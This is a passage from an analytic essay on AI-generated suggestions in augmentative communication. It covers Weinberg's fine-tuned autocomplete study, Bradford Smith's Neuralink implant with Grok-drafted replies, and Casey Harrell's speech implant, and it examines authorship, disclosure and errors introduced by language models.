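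Speed matters most for jokes. In *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2025), seven AAC users described what happens when a witty remark takes a minute to type. Six said they always felt behind in conversation. When asked to choose, four still said that expressing themselves mattered more than getting the timing right.

The researchers then built four joke-writing interfaces, all of which listened to the conversation through a microphone. One let the user pick remarks to joke about from a running transcript. Another offered keywords from the last few sentences, and a third added associations with those keywords. The fourth, "Full-auto", needed almost no input from the user. The model displayed the joke it selected as best, and the user could speak it, change it or ask for another.

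Five people tried them in role-played conversations with a researcher. Weinberg and colleagues concluded that AAC users will give up some control when timing is critical, which earlier studies had not found. None of the four people who used full-auto rated it unhelpful, and two liked it best for its simplicity. When the researcher asked one of those two her opinion of pineapple on pizza, she let full-auto answer that it was "like a funky dance party in your mouth". Asked how well the AI had matched her intentions, she replied, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it."

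Of the other two users, one asked for a new joke at least 24 times, used three, edited all three and otherwise typed their own. The other typed everything himself, perhaps because his eye-gaze keyboard covered the suggestions. The woman with the pineapple joke had a researcher enter her selections with a keyboard and mouse, so asking for a second joke was probably harder for her than for the others. The transcript interface, which gave users more control, also did better on timing and on matching what they meant. The study supports the claim that some people are sometimes happy to let a machine write jokes for them, but it is weak evidence that AAC users in general want to trade control for speed.

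### The clinicians' objection

*Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes Speak Ease, an app built at Northeastern University that does more to make generated text feel personal. It accepts typing, emojis or unclear speech, and the user specifies who is listening and chooses one of six moods. GPT-4o, a more recent OpenAI model, then writes four versions of the message, and the app speaks the chosen one in a clone of the user's voice.

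In the paper's example, John wants to say that he wants to eat pizza. With the mood set to happy and his mother listening, the system suggests "Mom, I'm so happy to eat pizza tonight!" With the mood set to sad and a friend listening, it suggests "I feel down today, maybe pizza will help." John supplied the pizza and the mood, but the model added "tonight" and the hope that pizza would help. Its instructions prohibit omitting any of the user's words but do not prohibit adding new ones.

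Xu and colleagues showed the app to four speech-language pathologists but no AAC users. The pathologists liked the voices cloned from their own speech but worried about the suggestions. One recalled an app that offers phrases according to the room its user is in: "And everybody said this sounds like facilitated communication." She asked, "Who is the author at the end of the day?" She added that a court might ask whether the AI had led the conversation, and described a client who had wanted vocabulary to talk about a legal incident. Another explained that clinicians won't supply words for an abuse allegation, because they would be leading the person.

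That comparison is about leading the user, which can happen without anyone guiding the user's hand. A menu of four sentences about what happened in a room may shape the answer even when the user chooses freely among them. The pathologists spoke from general experience, not from harm they had observed with Speak Ease. Still, they give the clearest reason in this research for knowing exactly which words a device offered before the user chose.

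### Training a model on one person's messages

If users want suggestions in their own style, an obvious step is to train the model on what they have said. Shen and colleagues expected this to produce text in a user's personal "voice". Tobias Weinberg tried this approach on himself in *I, Robot?*, a 2026 study he led.

From November 2024 to May 2025 he typed his face-to-face conversations in an app that logged his side of them. It collected 19,764 messages, averaging 8.5 words. Because of the logging, he swore less, gossiped less with the doorman and held back dark jokes, thinking, "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me." When he needed to complain about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app to keep the complaint out of the log.

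An automatic filter then removed another 269 messages as potentially offensive. Weinberg was content with this because he didn't trust the model to judge when profanity or dark humour would be welcome, and preferred to supply those himself. The remaining messages were his own, but they left out much of how he talks. The model in Speak Ease, by contrast, was told not to censor the speaker.

Weinberg and colleagues used these messages to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini, that is, to train the finished model further. They cut each message after every word and trained the model to supply the rest. From "hello, how are you?" it learned to complete "hello," with "how are you?", "hello, how" with "are you?", and so on. An eight-word message yields seven training examples. The training cost about $120. They chose this model over its rivals largely on Weinberg's judgment of how each one completed openings such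 as "my research is".

A suggested sentence is easier to trace to its source with retrieval than with fine-tuning. A retrieval system keeps Ruth's old messages as text, so it can show her the original and its date, and she can delete it. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside the model, which spreads Weinberg's habits and facts through those numbers and mixes them with everything OpenAI had already trained the model on. The app cannot identify the message a phrase came from, and removing a fact generally means training a new model.

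Weinberg's app also gave the model only the message he was typing. The model had no record of what his conversation partner had said or who the partner was, because he had found no workable way to mark where one conversation ended and the next began.

### What he accepted in three months

Weinberg used the app as his main device from June to August 2025. He composed 6,564 messages and accepted suggested words in 153 of them, about one in 43. Those 153 messages contained an average of 7.5 accepted words each, most often one and at most 55. If his messages were as long as before, roughly 2 per cent of his words came from the model.

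He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, a gain of about a third. This estimate is uncertain because the standard deviation with suggestions was 70.8, far larger than the average. He also chose when to accept suggestions, so the comparison may partly reflect the kinds of message the model handled well. Weinberg and colleagues call the improvement marginal and draw no conclusions from it.

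The model was good at explaining his research but poor in nearly all hurried situations. At one meeting he accepted nine suggestions in full, totalling 74 words, and felt they made him "shine". On the subway, with no signal, he waited until the next station to answer a new acquaintance so that he could use the model's polished summary. While he helped a friend debug code, the model gave him five usable words, and he ignored 738 suggestions. At an airport, late for a flight, he rejected all 130 suggestions.

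In 35 diary entries, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice at an average of 3.94 out of 5. The paper interprets this as a strong sense of authorship, which is reasonable, but he was rating whole days on which he had typed nearly everything himself. The score doesn't separately measure how much control he felt over the 153 messages that involved the model.

In one of these messages, to a Venezuelan he had just met, he typed "Mi research es" and the model added "en human computer interaction". He redirected the sentence with "I'm looking into how", the model offered "to ayudar a people with speech impairment", and he finished it himself. By the paper's count he typed 8 of the 25 words, but the fragments it prints give him 13 of 24, so the log may count differently. Either way, the model wrote a large share of the sentence in his own mixture of Spanish and English, and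 the sentence was true.

Weinberg was describing someone else's study, in which a person with cerebral palsy gave an account of their own life, when the model added "and later analyzed the themes in the responses," which he had not planned to say. He knew the study, saw that the phrase was correct and kept it. But the phrase would fit many interview studies, and the model had only the words he had typed as evidence that it fitted this one. The accuracy of what the listener heard depended entirely on Weinberg remembering the study and checking the suggestion.

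But his diary also records that, over time, he noticed the model drawing him towards familiar topics and vocabulary, "narrowing my expression rather than expanding it". Weinberg and colleagues distinguish planned writing, where the user already knows the sentence and a suggestion that is close but wrong is a distraction, from exploratory writing, where the user is still working out what to say. Suggestions helped more with exploratory writing, but that is also where a model is most likely to supply the idea, because the user has no finished thought to compare its suggestion with.

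### Private facts and unfinished messages

When Weinberg began telling someone about his family's history, the model completed the story after a couple of words. The details were accurate, though he had mentioned them only once or twice in seven months of messages. The model's suggestions also included his religious background when he introduced himself to an academic and when he chatted with a labmate about the weekend.

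Weinberg mostly shows people text on his phone, in large type, rather than having it spoken, because readers imagine a better tone of voice than a synthesiser produces. They often read along as he types, which speeds up the conversation. This meant they also read these suggestions, which occasionally exposed private information, and some took them for his words before he had accepted anything. With a device that only speaks, he could have ignored the suggestions without anyone else knowing.

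Here the listener received a message the speaker had not approved, although approval normally comes first. The confusion was worse because the message was accurate and convincingly imitated his style, whereas a clumsy or generic suggestion would have been easier to recognise as the machine's.

The same display also led to the opposite mistake, by the friend who was always wondering "if you or AI is talking to me". Going by the logs, it was nearly always Weinberg. The friend had seen suggestions appear briefly on the display but couldn't tell how often Weinberg used one, and began to doubt everything he said.

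### Why his own words do not settle authorship

The model trained on Weinberg's messages can suggest words that do not appear in them. When he was describing a pizza crust, it suggested "doradito", a word that isn't in those messages but that he says is exactly what he and other young Argentines would use. It came from GPT-4.1-mini's general knowledge, steered by his style.

The most likely sentence may not be the one he intends. A model that has learned how he usually answers will suggest the usual answer, so it is least reliable when he wants to say something out of character. It had also learned from an edited sample that left out the swearing, the gossip and any mention of the neighbour. Weinberg and colleagues warn of a loop in which the model learns a well-behaved version of the person and its suggestions then nudge the person towards that version.

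The user kept every suggested word in 114 of the 153 messages, but the log doesn't show whether he was about to type those words or accepted them as close enough. In some of these messages, the model surely suggested what he was about to type, and accepting those words is no different from using a faster keyboard. But the ending about themes in the responses, which he hadn't planned, would also count as a perfect match.

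Frisch and colleagues suggest having users review their own logs and rate the accuracy of each AI-assisted message and how much agency they kept. That would help, although people may come to remember a sentence they approved as the one they meant. A stricter check would hide the suggestion in a random sample of messages, let the user finish, and compare their ending with the suggested one. This would slow the user down, so it suits a research trial better than daily life. A mismatch would not prove that an accepted suggestion was inauthentic, because people sometimes prefer a better phrase to the one they had in mind.

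### What a single fast typist cannot show

Weinberg is an unusual AAC user. He types fast on an ordinary phone, he designed the app around his own habits, and as a researcher he has a professional interest in noticing how it affected him. The observations in his diary are therefore unusually perceptive, but his acceptance rate is a poor guide to other users' rates.

He could dismiss a suggestion without an extra keystroke by typing over it, but unwanted ones still got in his way at the airport and slowed the conversation about his friend's code. Accepting an average suggestion of 7.5 words saved him about 14 seconds. The same suggestion would save Ruth at least 45 seconds at her eye-typing speed, and she is more likely to be tired. She might accept suggestions far more often than his one message in 43, and for worse reasons, so her rate can't be worked out from his.

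Weinberg and colleagues say their conclusions assume a literate user without cognitive impairments who can read a suggestion before approving it. They didn't measure the effort of reading suggestions or interview the people the participant talked to, whose reactions are recorded only in his diary. The three-month study was also too short to find out whether his writing style drifts towards the model's.

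### Which of these messages would need disclosure

Most listeners would not learn anything useful from a label on AI-generated words. When Weinberg accepts the model's suggestion for the last word of a sentence he has nearly finished, knowing this doesn't help his listener. The bilingual sentence about his research seems a harder case because the model wrote so much of it, but the new acquaintance wanted to know what he does and found out. He also used the model to explain to a labmate that a knish is "basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes". She needed to know whether the description was right, and it was.

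Whether it matters that the device suggested nine of his sentences at the meeting depends on who was listening and why. Colleagues who wanted to understand the project did not need to know. The source of those 74 words would have been relevant if somebody had been judging how well he explains himself unprepared, as in an oral examination. A fair examiner would then have to set the same rule for speaking candidates, who bring notes and rehearsed answers. The unplanned ending seems harmless in conversation, but neither it nor the pathologists' menu of phrases would be acceptable in sworn testimony unless the court could see what the device had offered.

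A witness who accepts a suggested sentence ending is vouching for a detail that came from the model, and the court should be able to learn that from the device's log.

When partners read text that Weinberg had not yet accepted, they needed to know at that moment that the message was unfinished. Telling them later that AI wrote it would not address the problem, which was that he had not said it.

A single explanation would probably help his friends more than labels on individual messages. He could tell them that the app suggests endings, that he sometimes takes one, and that he has chosen to say everything he finally shows them. This would at least have given the doubting friend a sense of proportion. It would not remove every doubt, because people often claim authorship of AI-generated text that they don't feel is their own, which researchers call the AI ghostwriter effect.

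### Marking suggestions on the screen

Weinberg's app already showed suggestions in grey and turned them into ordinary text only when he tapped them. This cue was enough for Weinberg, who knew what grey meant, but not for people glancing at his phone in a bar.

One option is to keep the suggested words in colour after the user accepts them, so that readers can always see which ones the model wrote. I doubt many users would want this.

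The bilingual message would reach a stranger in two colours, inviting comment on how he wrote it when he wanted to talk about his work. *Let's look before we leap*, a handout from the communication app maker AssistiveWare, notes that professionals worry about models altering or inventing content, while AAC users also worry about being unfairly judged over authorship. Weinberg and colleagues likewise cite earlier findings that AAC users fear seeming lazy or inauthentic when they rely on generated replies. When people accept a suggested phrase in an email, the recipient doesn't see it marked.

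Hiding the suggestions from partners would protect his privacy, but if he turns the phone away, they can't read along and his conversations slow down. Devices with a second view could solve this by showing suggestions on the user's side and only accepted words on the partner's. On a single phone, the app could keep suggestions small and near the keyboard, away from the large type meant for partners. Weinberg also had a switch that turned suggestions off, which is the simplest protection when a conversation is private or rushed.

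On the user's own screen, colouring the model's words until the message is sent would let Ruth see at a glance that "leaving at nine" came from the model and is worth checking. The colour would take some of her attention and might get in the way on an already crowded eye-gaze screen, so she should be able to switch it off. Weinberg and colleagues did not compare different displays, and how well any of these arrangements would work for slower typists is still unknown.

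## Bradford Smith's brain implant and the replies drafted by Grok

Unlike Tobias Weinberg, who could explain his app to the friends around him, Bradford Smith was writing to strangers, who knew only what he told them about how he wrote. On 27 April 2025 Smith, a father of three in Arizona who has ALS and cannot speak, announced on the social network X that he had a brain implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. Neuralink makes brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands, text or speech. Smith was the third person to receive its implant and the first who couldn't speak. "I am typing this with my brain," he wrote, in a post that Fox News quoted two days later. "It is my primary communication." He told people to ask him anything and promised to answer at least every verified user, and the chatbot Grok drafted some of his answers.

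### What the implant does and what Grok does

Before the implant, Smith used an eye tracker, as Ruth does. "I used to type 100 words per minute," he says in Core Memory's *Mr. Smith Gets A Neuralink Implant*, a first-hand account of his case. "Now I am lucky to get five." The tracker also failed in bright light, so his family kept the curtains drawn.

In November 2024, surgeons and a robot placed the implant in Smith's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When he imagines moving, the implant picks up the signals, and software on his laptop works out where he wants the cursor to go. He writes by picking letters with the cursor. The implant supplies no words, unlike newer ones that decode attempted speech. According to FOX 29's *3rd Neuralink brain implant patient able to communicate despite non-verbal ALS*, he also made himself a keypad for commands such as copy, paste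 and undo.

For conversation, he has a separate chat application that Neuralink's engineers built for him in a few weeks. It listens to the people around him and shows possible replies written by Grok. Smith clicks one, and a clone of his old voice says it aloud. His family made the clone from recordings with ElevenLabs software.

AI therefore does three jobs for Smith: it decodes his movements, writes sentences and produces the voice. Press accounts soon confused them. Tubefilter (2025) credited Grok with the voice. A commentator for CAFE wrote that Grok turns Smith's thoughts into polished sentences, although nobody has described Grok as receiving his brain signals. RoboHorizon went further with the headline *Grok Finishes His Sentences, Neuralink Reads His Mind* (2025), though its article explains that the implant reads only movement signals. A reader who believes such a headline will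 take Grok's wording for Smith's own. The editorial *The ethics of speech ownership in the context of neural control* argues that misconceptions about who owns the speech could jeopardise acceptance of implants that produce it.

| Message | Idea | Wording | Sound | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed post announcing the implant | Smith | Smith, as far as anyone has reported | None (text) | Smith |
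| Drafted answer on X | Smith, at least in part | Grok | None (text) | Smith, who took responsibility for it |
| Spoken reply from the chat application | Grok, from overheard talk | Grok | Clone of Smith's voice | Smith, from a list of options |

### The post and the answers on X

Smith's announcement was true, but the phrase "with my brain" leaves out the cursor, the keyboard and the decoding software, so a hopeful reader could think that the implant transcribes thoughts. A short post can't explain all that, but Smith did explain it in the video he released with the post, where he said that AI decodes his intended movements to move the cursor.

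The replies are harder to defend. One, to a user called Adrian Dittmann, opened, "Hey Adrian, it's Brad — typing this straight from my brain!" It compared him to a cyborg and said his cursor had "acted like a drunk mouse" until weeks of training improved his control. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann points to the long dashes, which are common in chatbot prose. Users also noticed the sophisticated wording and perfect punctuation, according to CAFE.

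These are poor clues, since many people like dashes. An AAC user who has spelled out a well-punctuated sentence shouldn't have to defend it. But in this case, Smith confirmed to Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review that he had used AI. "I asked Grok to use that text to give full answers," he said. He added, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

So the opening line was misleading. "This" refers to the answer, which Grok had drafted. Smith's brain signals did move the cursor he used to instruct Grok and post the answer, so the line is true in a stretched sense, but hardly anyone would read it that way.

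The rest of the answer, which mentions training with imagined hand and jaw movements, is better supported. Core Memory reports that imagining a hand on a mouse worked badly at first, because Smith had spent four years steering with his eyes, and that he and the engineers took weeks to find other movements. Grok is unlikely to have guessed the detail about the jaw. The cyborg reference may well be Smith's too, since Tanaka (2025), in *Neuralink's 1st ALS Patient*, lists his X account as ALScyborg. Anyone could have come up with the drunk mouse. Neither Tangermann nor CAFE explains what "that text" was, so we can't tell how much Smith had already written and how much Grok filled in.

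Smith had good reason to want help. The parts of this answer that Tangermann quotes run to 63 words. At five words a minute, typing them would take nearly 13 minutes, and 50 answers of that length would take more than ten hours. The implant let him type faster than that, but not much faster, according to Core Memory. Without help, he could have answered in three or four words or broken his promise to the people asking. Few people would have objected to a human assistant drafting the answers, although an assistant would probably have hesitated to write "typing this straight from my brain".

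### A bouquet of carrots

In the best-known spoken reply, Grok supplied the idea as well as the words. A friend wanted suggestions for what to get his girlfriend, who loves horses. Smith chose Grok's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, which was spoken in his cloned voice. In the video, he compliments the software for the idea, saying, "What a creative and funny idea."

Smith gave this reply by clicking on a finished sentence, so "typing with my brain" would be a wrong description of it. He didn't describe it as typing, and said in the same video that the application listens to the conversation and offers him things to say.

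Smith's approval of the reply seems valid, since he understood the question, read the answer and liked it. If his friend gave him too much credit for wit, that did little harm. The commentator for CAFE worries about a more serious case, where Smith tries to state his medical preferences and the AI makes up treatment details he never mentioned. A doctor who knew how the application worked could ask him to spell out the important part, however long it took.

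For years, Smith had used his eye tracker to play saved film quotes to his sons, such as "Help, help. I'm being repressed" from Monty Python. He also played some to Musk in a video call before the operation, and Musk laughed. Anyone who knows the film recognises the quotation, but Grok's jokes are new each time, so listeners can't recognise them as words Smith didn't write.

Smith says the hardest thing about ALS is that he thinks faster than he can type, and that the application "keeps me in the conversation". With the eye tracker, he had mostly talked to his family to ask for things he needed. RoboHorizon quotes him as saying, "My problem is that I enjoy the ridiculous answers it gives me," and reports that he can choose whether they are serious, joking or angry. Apart from efficiency, Grok gives him a funny remark to make while the conversation is still on the subject, which he could rarely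 manage by typing.

Core Memory found the software good for one or two quick responses but not for the flow of a typical conversation. None of the accounts of Smith includes a count like the one in Weinberg's log, so the share of his speech that Grok has written is unknown.

The application also has to pick up what the people around Smith say, including the three children in his house and the parents who come over to talk when he takes his laptop to places like the school gym. Their words shape the suggestions, and since Grok is xAI's service, some record of what they say presumably reaches xAI. Smith's friends may be happy with this, but a parent who says hello at a robotics competition probably doesn't know it is happening.

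### What Smith disclosed, and to whom

Smith was open about the spoken replies from the start. In his launch video, he mentioned Grok 3 and the voice clone and told the story of the carrots. He volunteered that story, though Tangermann presents it as something Smith "was willing to admit" to MIT Technology Review.

Smith disclosed Grok's part in his answers on X only afterwards. His answer to Dittmann, as quoted, doesn't mention Grok. If anything, the video gave viewers reason to think that Grok helped Smith talk but that he typed his own posts. The correction reached readers of MIT Technology Review and of the outlets that repeated it, who may not have been the people who had asked him questions.

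"I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft" is still a good disclosure. It attributes the wording to Grok, and Smith takes responsibility for the result, like someone who signs a letter that another person drafted. Its main fault was that it came late. It also doesn't tell readers which ideas were his, but few would need to know that when the subject is a drunk mouse.

Smith could have added one line to his original post: "Grok drafts my longer answers, and I check them before posting." Those 11 words would have taken him about two minutes to type at his old speed, and they would have covered the whole thread. They would have been more informative than "I use AI", which is true even of the post he typed letter by letter, because AI decodes his cursor movements.

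With that line in place, readers would have known that the fluent answers didn't show what the implant lets a person write. This matters more than it would in small talk, because people were reading the thread as evidence about an experimental device, and some of them may have been paralysed and considering volunteering for brain surgery. Anyone who noticed the dashes would have had nothing to expose, because Smith would already have disclosed Grok's role. But "typing this straight from my brain" would still have been inaccurate, so Smith would have had to delete it or type the answer himself.

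### A model with his own opinions

Tangermann worries that generative AI could put words in Smith's mouth and take away some of his authenticity. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that "there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy", and that an implant combined with AI can be much faster.

Smith can tell at a glance whether an answer is factually accurate, but it is harder for him to judge whether it is what he would have said. Weinberg had the same difficulty when he was still working out what to say. In *Ethical issues raised by incorporating personalized language models into brain-computer interface communication*, Klein, Kinsella and colleagues used 15 interviews and 51 online surveys to collect the views of people who may one day need such a device because they could lose speech and movement to neurodegenerative disease.

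Smith wants a more "personal" model, one that "trains on my past writing and answers with my opinions and style". The commentator for CAFE takes this as a sign that he is aware of the tensions. He may be, but he may also just want answers that need less editing.

Smith's wish goes further than what Weinberg and colleagues built. Their model finished sentences that Weinberg had begun, while Smith wants one that answers for him. It would probably sound more like him than Grok does, and it would avoid some opinions he doesn't hold. But like Ruth's old messages, its answers could be out of date, and a friend who heard them in Smith's style and voice would have little reason to question them. Smith could catch an outdated answer if he read the suggestion as carefully as he would read a stranger's.

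### One owner for the implant, the chatbot and the platform

Musk controlled Neuralink, Grok's maker xAI, and X. Tangermann asks whether Musk could therefore be influencing Smith's answers, but offers no evidence that he was. Smith's enthusiasm can be explained without interference, since the family were firm Musk supporters before the operation, according to Core Memory.

A subtler bias is more plausible. Suppose a neighbour asks Smith whether the implant is better than the eye tracker, and every reply Grok offers praises the implant. If Smith has a complaint, he must type it out slowly while the neighbour waits. SocializeChat, the Mandarin system, favoured yes without any commercial motive, so a bias like this could arise by accident. The owner of both products would have little reason to look for it. An outside tester could check by asking the same question about Neuralink's implant and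 a competitor's, then comparing the suggested replies.

Neuralink also gains from the publicity, and Musk shared Smith's announcement. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* quotes the company's president, DJ Seo, who expects an otherwise healthy person to get an implant within three or four years and talks about using implants to speak to AI models. Smith's thread was thus both a patient's account of his life and good advertising for a combination of implant and AI that Neuralink hopes to sell more widely. The one-line disclosure would have helped here too, because it names Grok, whereas "AI-assisted" would have hidden that Musk's chatbot was helping to praise his implant on his own platform.

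Tanaka disclosed more about such ties in the notes for a podcast interview with Smith. According to the notes, Smith approved the final version before its release, and Tanaka may own a stake in Musk's companies.

An implant maker can use a chatbot that has a different owner. Synchron, a rival, built its chat feature on OpenAI's models, according to a report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. That removes one conflict of interest, although OpenAI has its own products to promote. The commentator for CAFE, who was taking part in UNESCO's negotiations on neurotechnology, wants the law to give AI systems connected to brains a fiduciary duty. They would have to put the user ahead of shareholders and advertisers, much as a doctor must act in a patient's interest. Such a duty could rule out suggested replies that favour the manufacturer, but the neighbour would still not know who had written the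 reply Smith chose.

### Smith and Neuralink since 2025

PetaPixel's *Man Can See His Family Again Thanks to Insta360 Camera* (November 2025) reported that Smith, who can't turn his head, was using the implant to steer a webcam, look around and take photographs. This use involves no words, so it raises no question about who wrote them.

*В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* (Гоменюк, 2026) reported on 2 November 2026 that Neuralink had built Grok into its interface and added a way to talk directly by phone. Smith worked with the engineers on his custom version and knew what Grok was doing. People who get it ready-made may know less. If they can use Grok's replies on a call, the other person will hear a voice but won't see the cursor or the list of options.

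## Brain-to-speech systems: how much the language model supplies

Bradford Smith's implant moves a cursor, and either Smith or Grok supplies the words. In a newer kind of implant, electrodes record from the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue and jaw while a paralysed person tries to talk, and software converts the recordings into words. These systems also use a language model, but its role is narrower than Grok's. It ranks the sentences that could fit the brain signals, and the system selects the most likely one. Whether that sentence is the user's own depends on how much the signals narrow the options before the model ranks them.

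### From attempted speech to a spoken sentence

The best-documented user is Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who has had an implant from the University of California, Davis, since 2023. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system turns his attempts to speak into sentences.

Harrell has 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. They pick up the firing of nearby nerve cells, which changes with the movement he is attempting. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts this activity into probabilities for the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of American English, as well as for silence and a blank that helps the program line up sounds with time. The output contains no words yet, only probabilities such as 55 per cent "b" and 45 per cent "p" at a given moment.

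A language model then assembles the phonemes into words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. It keeps many candidate sentences, because an unlikely guess at one sound may fit once the next word arrives. The 2024 version kept the 100 most likely, according to the summary *A Lost Voice Regained*. When Harrell stops, a large language model rescores the candidates, and the highest-scoring one becomes the final sentence. With the newest decoder, this last stage typically takes about 1.8 seconds, including 1.6 for language modelling. Provisional words appear on the screen while he is still trying to speak, so a reader may see the sentence change at the end.

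Finally, if Harrell wants, a synthesiser reads the sentence aloud in a clone of his old voice.

### When the language model overrides the brain signals

Suppose Ruth has an implant like Harrell's and wants to say "pills" in one sentence and "bills" in another. The lips close in the same way for "p" and "b". Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the report of Harrell's first months, found that the decoder tended to confuse sounds that people articulate similarly. To choose between the two words, the software multiplies two numbers for each candidate word w:

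score(w) = B(w) × L(w)

B(w) measures how well the word w fits the brain signals. L(w) is the probability the language model gives w based on the preceding words. The figures here are invented.

| What Ruth is trying to say | B, pills / bills | L, pills / bills | Score, pills / bills | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's time to take my pills." | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.2 / 0.001 | 0.09 / 0.00055 | "pills", correct |
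| "Can you bring me my bills?" | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.01 / 0.002 | 0.003 / 0.0014 | "pills", wrong |

In the first sentence, the signals slightly favour "bills", but the language model corrects the word to "pills" because people hardly ever take their bills at a set time. In the second, the signals correctly favour "bills" by more than two to one, but the model favours "pills" by five to one, so the device says "pills". Ruth's carer hears a clear request for medicine and has no reason to query it. If Ruth had slurred the word herself, the carer would probably have asked which she meant.

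Real systems score whole sentences, and their designers can choose how much weight to give the language model. If the software took the square root of L before multiplying, "bills" would narrowly win the second sentence, by 0.031 to 0.030, and "pills" would still easily win the first. But giving the language model less weight also leaves more of the decoder's errors uncorrected. No setting removes both kinds of error, and a heavily weighted model will add errors mostly to unusual remarks.

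The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that an earlier speech implant had a word error rate of 23.8 per cent with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 9.1 per cent with 50 words. The smaller vocabulary left the software fewer wrong words to choose from, which gives some idea of how much the software's assumptions can contribute to accuracy. Accuracy figures for speech implants are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the vocabulary size.

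### Harrell's first eight months with the implant

Harrell joined BrainGate2, a clinical trial of implanted electrodes, and had his surgery in July 2023. Strangers could not understand his speech, and people who knew it well could follow about 7 words a minute. He typed about 6 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse.

In the first session, the participant chose from 50 words, and the system decoded his words with 99.6 per cent accuracy after 30 minutes of training. The researchers did not score the first block because he was crying with joy as the words came up. Accuracy with the full vocabulary was 90.2 per cent in the second session and later reached 97.5 per cent at about 32 words a minute.

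These figures come from a copy task. A sentence appears on a screen, Harrell tries to say it, and the researchers compare the decoded words with the original. The decoder has no access to the original, and a language model alone would almost never produce the same sentence, so the score is good evidence that the words came from his brain activity. Harrell could still make sounds, so the researchers also had to rule out that the system was recognising his voice. They used no microphone for decoding and found no sign that vibrations from his voice had leaked into the brain recordings.

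Free conversation is harder to score, because only Harrell knows what he meant to say. The researchers established his intended words for 925 of the 1,189 sentences they tried, by asking him, considering the context and looking at the phoneme probabilities. The error rate in those 925 was 3.7 per cent. Card and colleagues think that counting only these sentences may have made the rate look too high, but it could equally have made the rate look too low if the sentences nobody could reconstruct had the most errors. Using context to work out his intended words is also slightly circular, since the language model had already used it to choose the words.

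For one session, they checked all 43 sentences with Harrell himself and found an error rate of 2.5 per cent over 873 words, a small but much cleaner sample.

### Nearly two years at home

At first, a researcher had to be present whenever Harrell used the system. From day 281 after the surgery, his carers could connect it themselves in about 20 minutes, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. By the end of the home study, he had used it for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences, nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. He talked to family and friends, wrote emails and kept a full-time job. He is now 47, according to UC Davis Health (2026).

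After each sentence, Harrell can correct the text and then rate it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. He does this by looking at on-screen buttons or moving a cursor, then decides whether to have the sentence spoken. Card and colleagues asked him to be strict, counting "cats" for "cat" as an error. By his ratings, 53.3 per cent of the sentences were correct without changes, he corrected another 12.9 per cent, 26.1 per cent were mostly correct and about 8 per cent were incorrect.

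According to the study's summary, Harrell labelled 92 per cent of sentences as at least mostly correct. The US National Institutes of Health's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) splits this into 79 per cent that he rated correct or mostly correct and 13 per cent that he corrected. In answers printed in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), Harrell says he uses "mostly correct" when at least two thirds of the words are right, although in his longer sentences the figure is usually 85 to 95 per cent.

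The study also reports 99.2 per cent word accuracy, yet only 53.3 per cent of sentences were right the first time. His sentences averaged nearly 11 words, so if errors fell at random, 99.2 per cent accuracy would leave about 92 per cent of them without a mistake. But the 99.2 per cent figure comes from copy tasks in which he tried to speak aloud. At home he came to prefer mouthing the words silently, which was less tiring and much faster. Silent copying was 96.5 per cent accurate, which would leave about 68 per cent of sentences without a mistake. Fatigue, very long utterances, unpredictable topics and a software bug that the team fixed on day 412 probably account for much of the remaining gap.

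Nobody can check Harrell's ratings independently. One reviewer raised the reliance on self-reports in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026), and Card and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. Harrell had a good reason to be honest, because the ratings help to train the decoder he depends on, and he reported pressing the wrong button less than 1 per cent of the time. Tobias Weinberg has to switch to another app to complain about a neighbour, but Harrell can use a privacy mode that switches off all logging. The ratings leave out anything he said in that mode.

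### Mistakes that read like good sentences

Harrell let the researchers publish some of his sentences with the ratings he gave them. He marked "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. At least two thirds of it should be right, but a listener can't tell whether that includes "killer whales". "Thank you and i will have this later" has one wrong word, but no reader could tell which. Badly garbled sentences may do less harm, since a phrase like "the premium waters for the anna doll" at least makes people ask what he meant.

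Most of the alternatives he sees when correcting a sentence also come from the software. From day 227, he could pick from the five most likely sentences. Since day 462, he has been able to select a wrong word and replace it with one from a list of words that fit the context. In the sentences he corrected, he changed about one word in eight. He says he can nearly always fix a word or two, but gets a sentence completely right only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. If the word he wants isn't on the list, he can spell it out or use an on-screen keyboard, which takes longer.

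Harrell has noticed that the decoder does better with more context and worse on sentences of about three words or fewer. He also thinks that most of the completely wrong sentences come from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". So the system is less dependable for short answers and precise terms, which matter a great deal in a hospital or a court. A doctor who needs a yes or no from him would do better to have him select it with his eyes.

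Since day 361, the language model has also used his recent sentences to choose between candidates. This should help when he stays on one subject, but it could also lead the software to repeat a mistake. If it has just written "pills" when Ruth meant "bills", it is more likely to write "pills" again.

Even so, the language model contributes much less to Harrell's sentences than Grok did to Smith's carrot joke. It doesn't supply the idea, and the brain signals rule out nearly everything it might otherwise have written. When Harrell has read a sentence and marked it correct, the idea, the wording and the approval are his. Telling his listeners that AI generated the sentence would mislead them more than saying nothing.

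The synthesiser's voice comes from recordings made before his illness, such as podcasts, and his family said it sounded like him. But the decoder sends the synthesiser only text, so the synthesiser has to predict the intonation from the words. If he means "great" sarcastically, it may come out sincere.

### Sound without a dictionary

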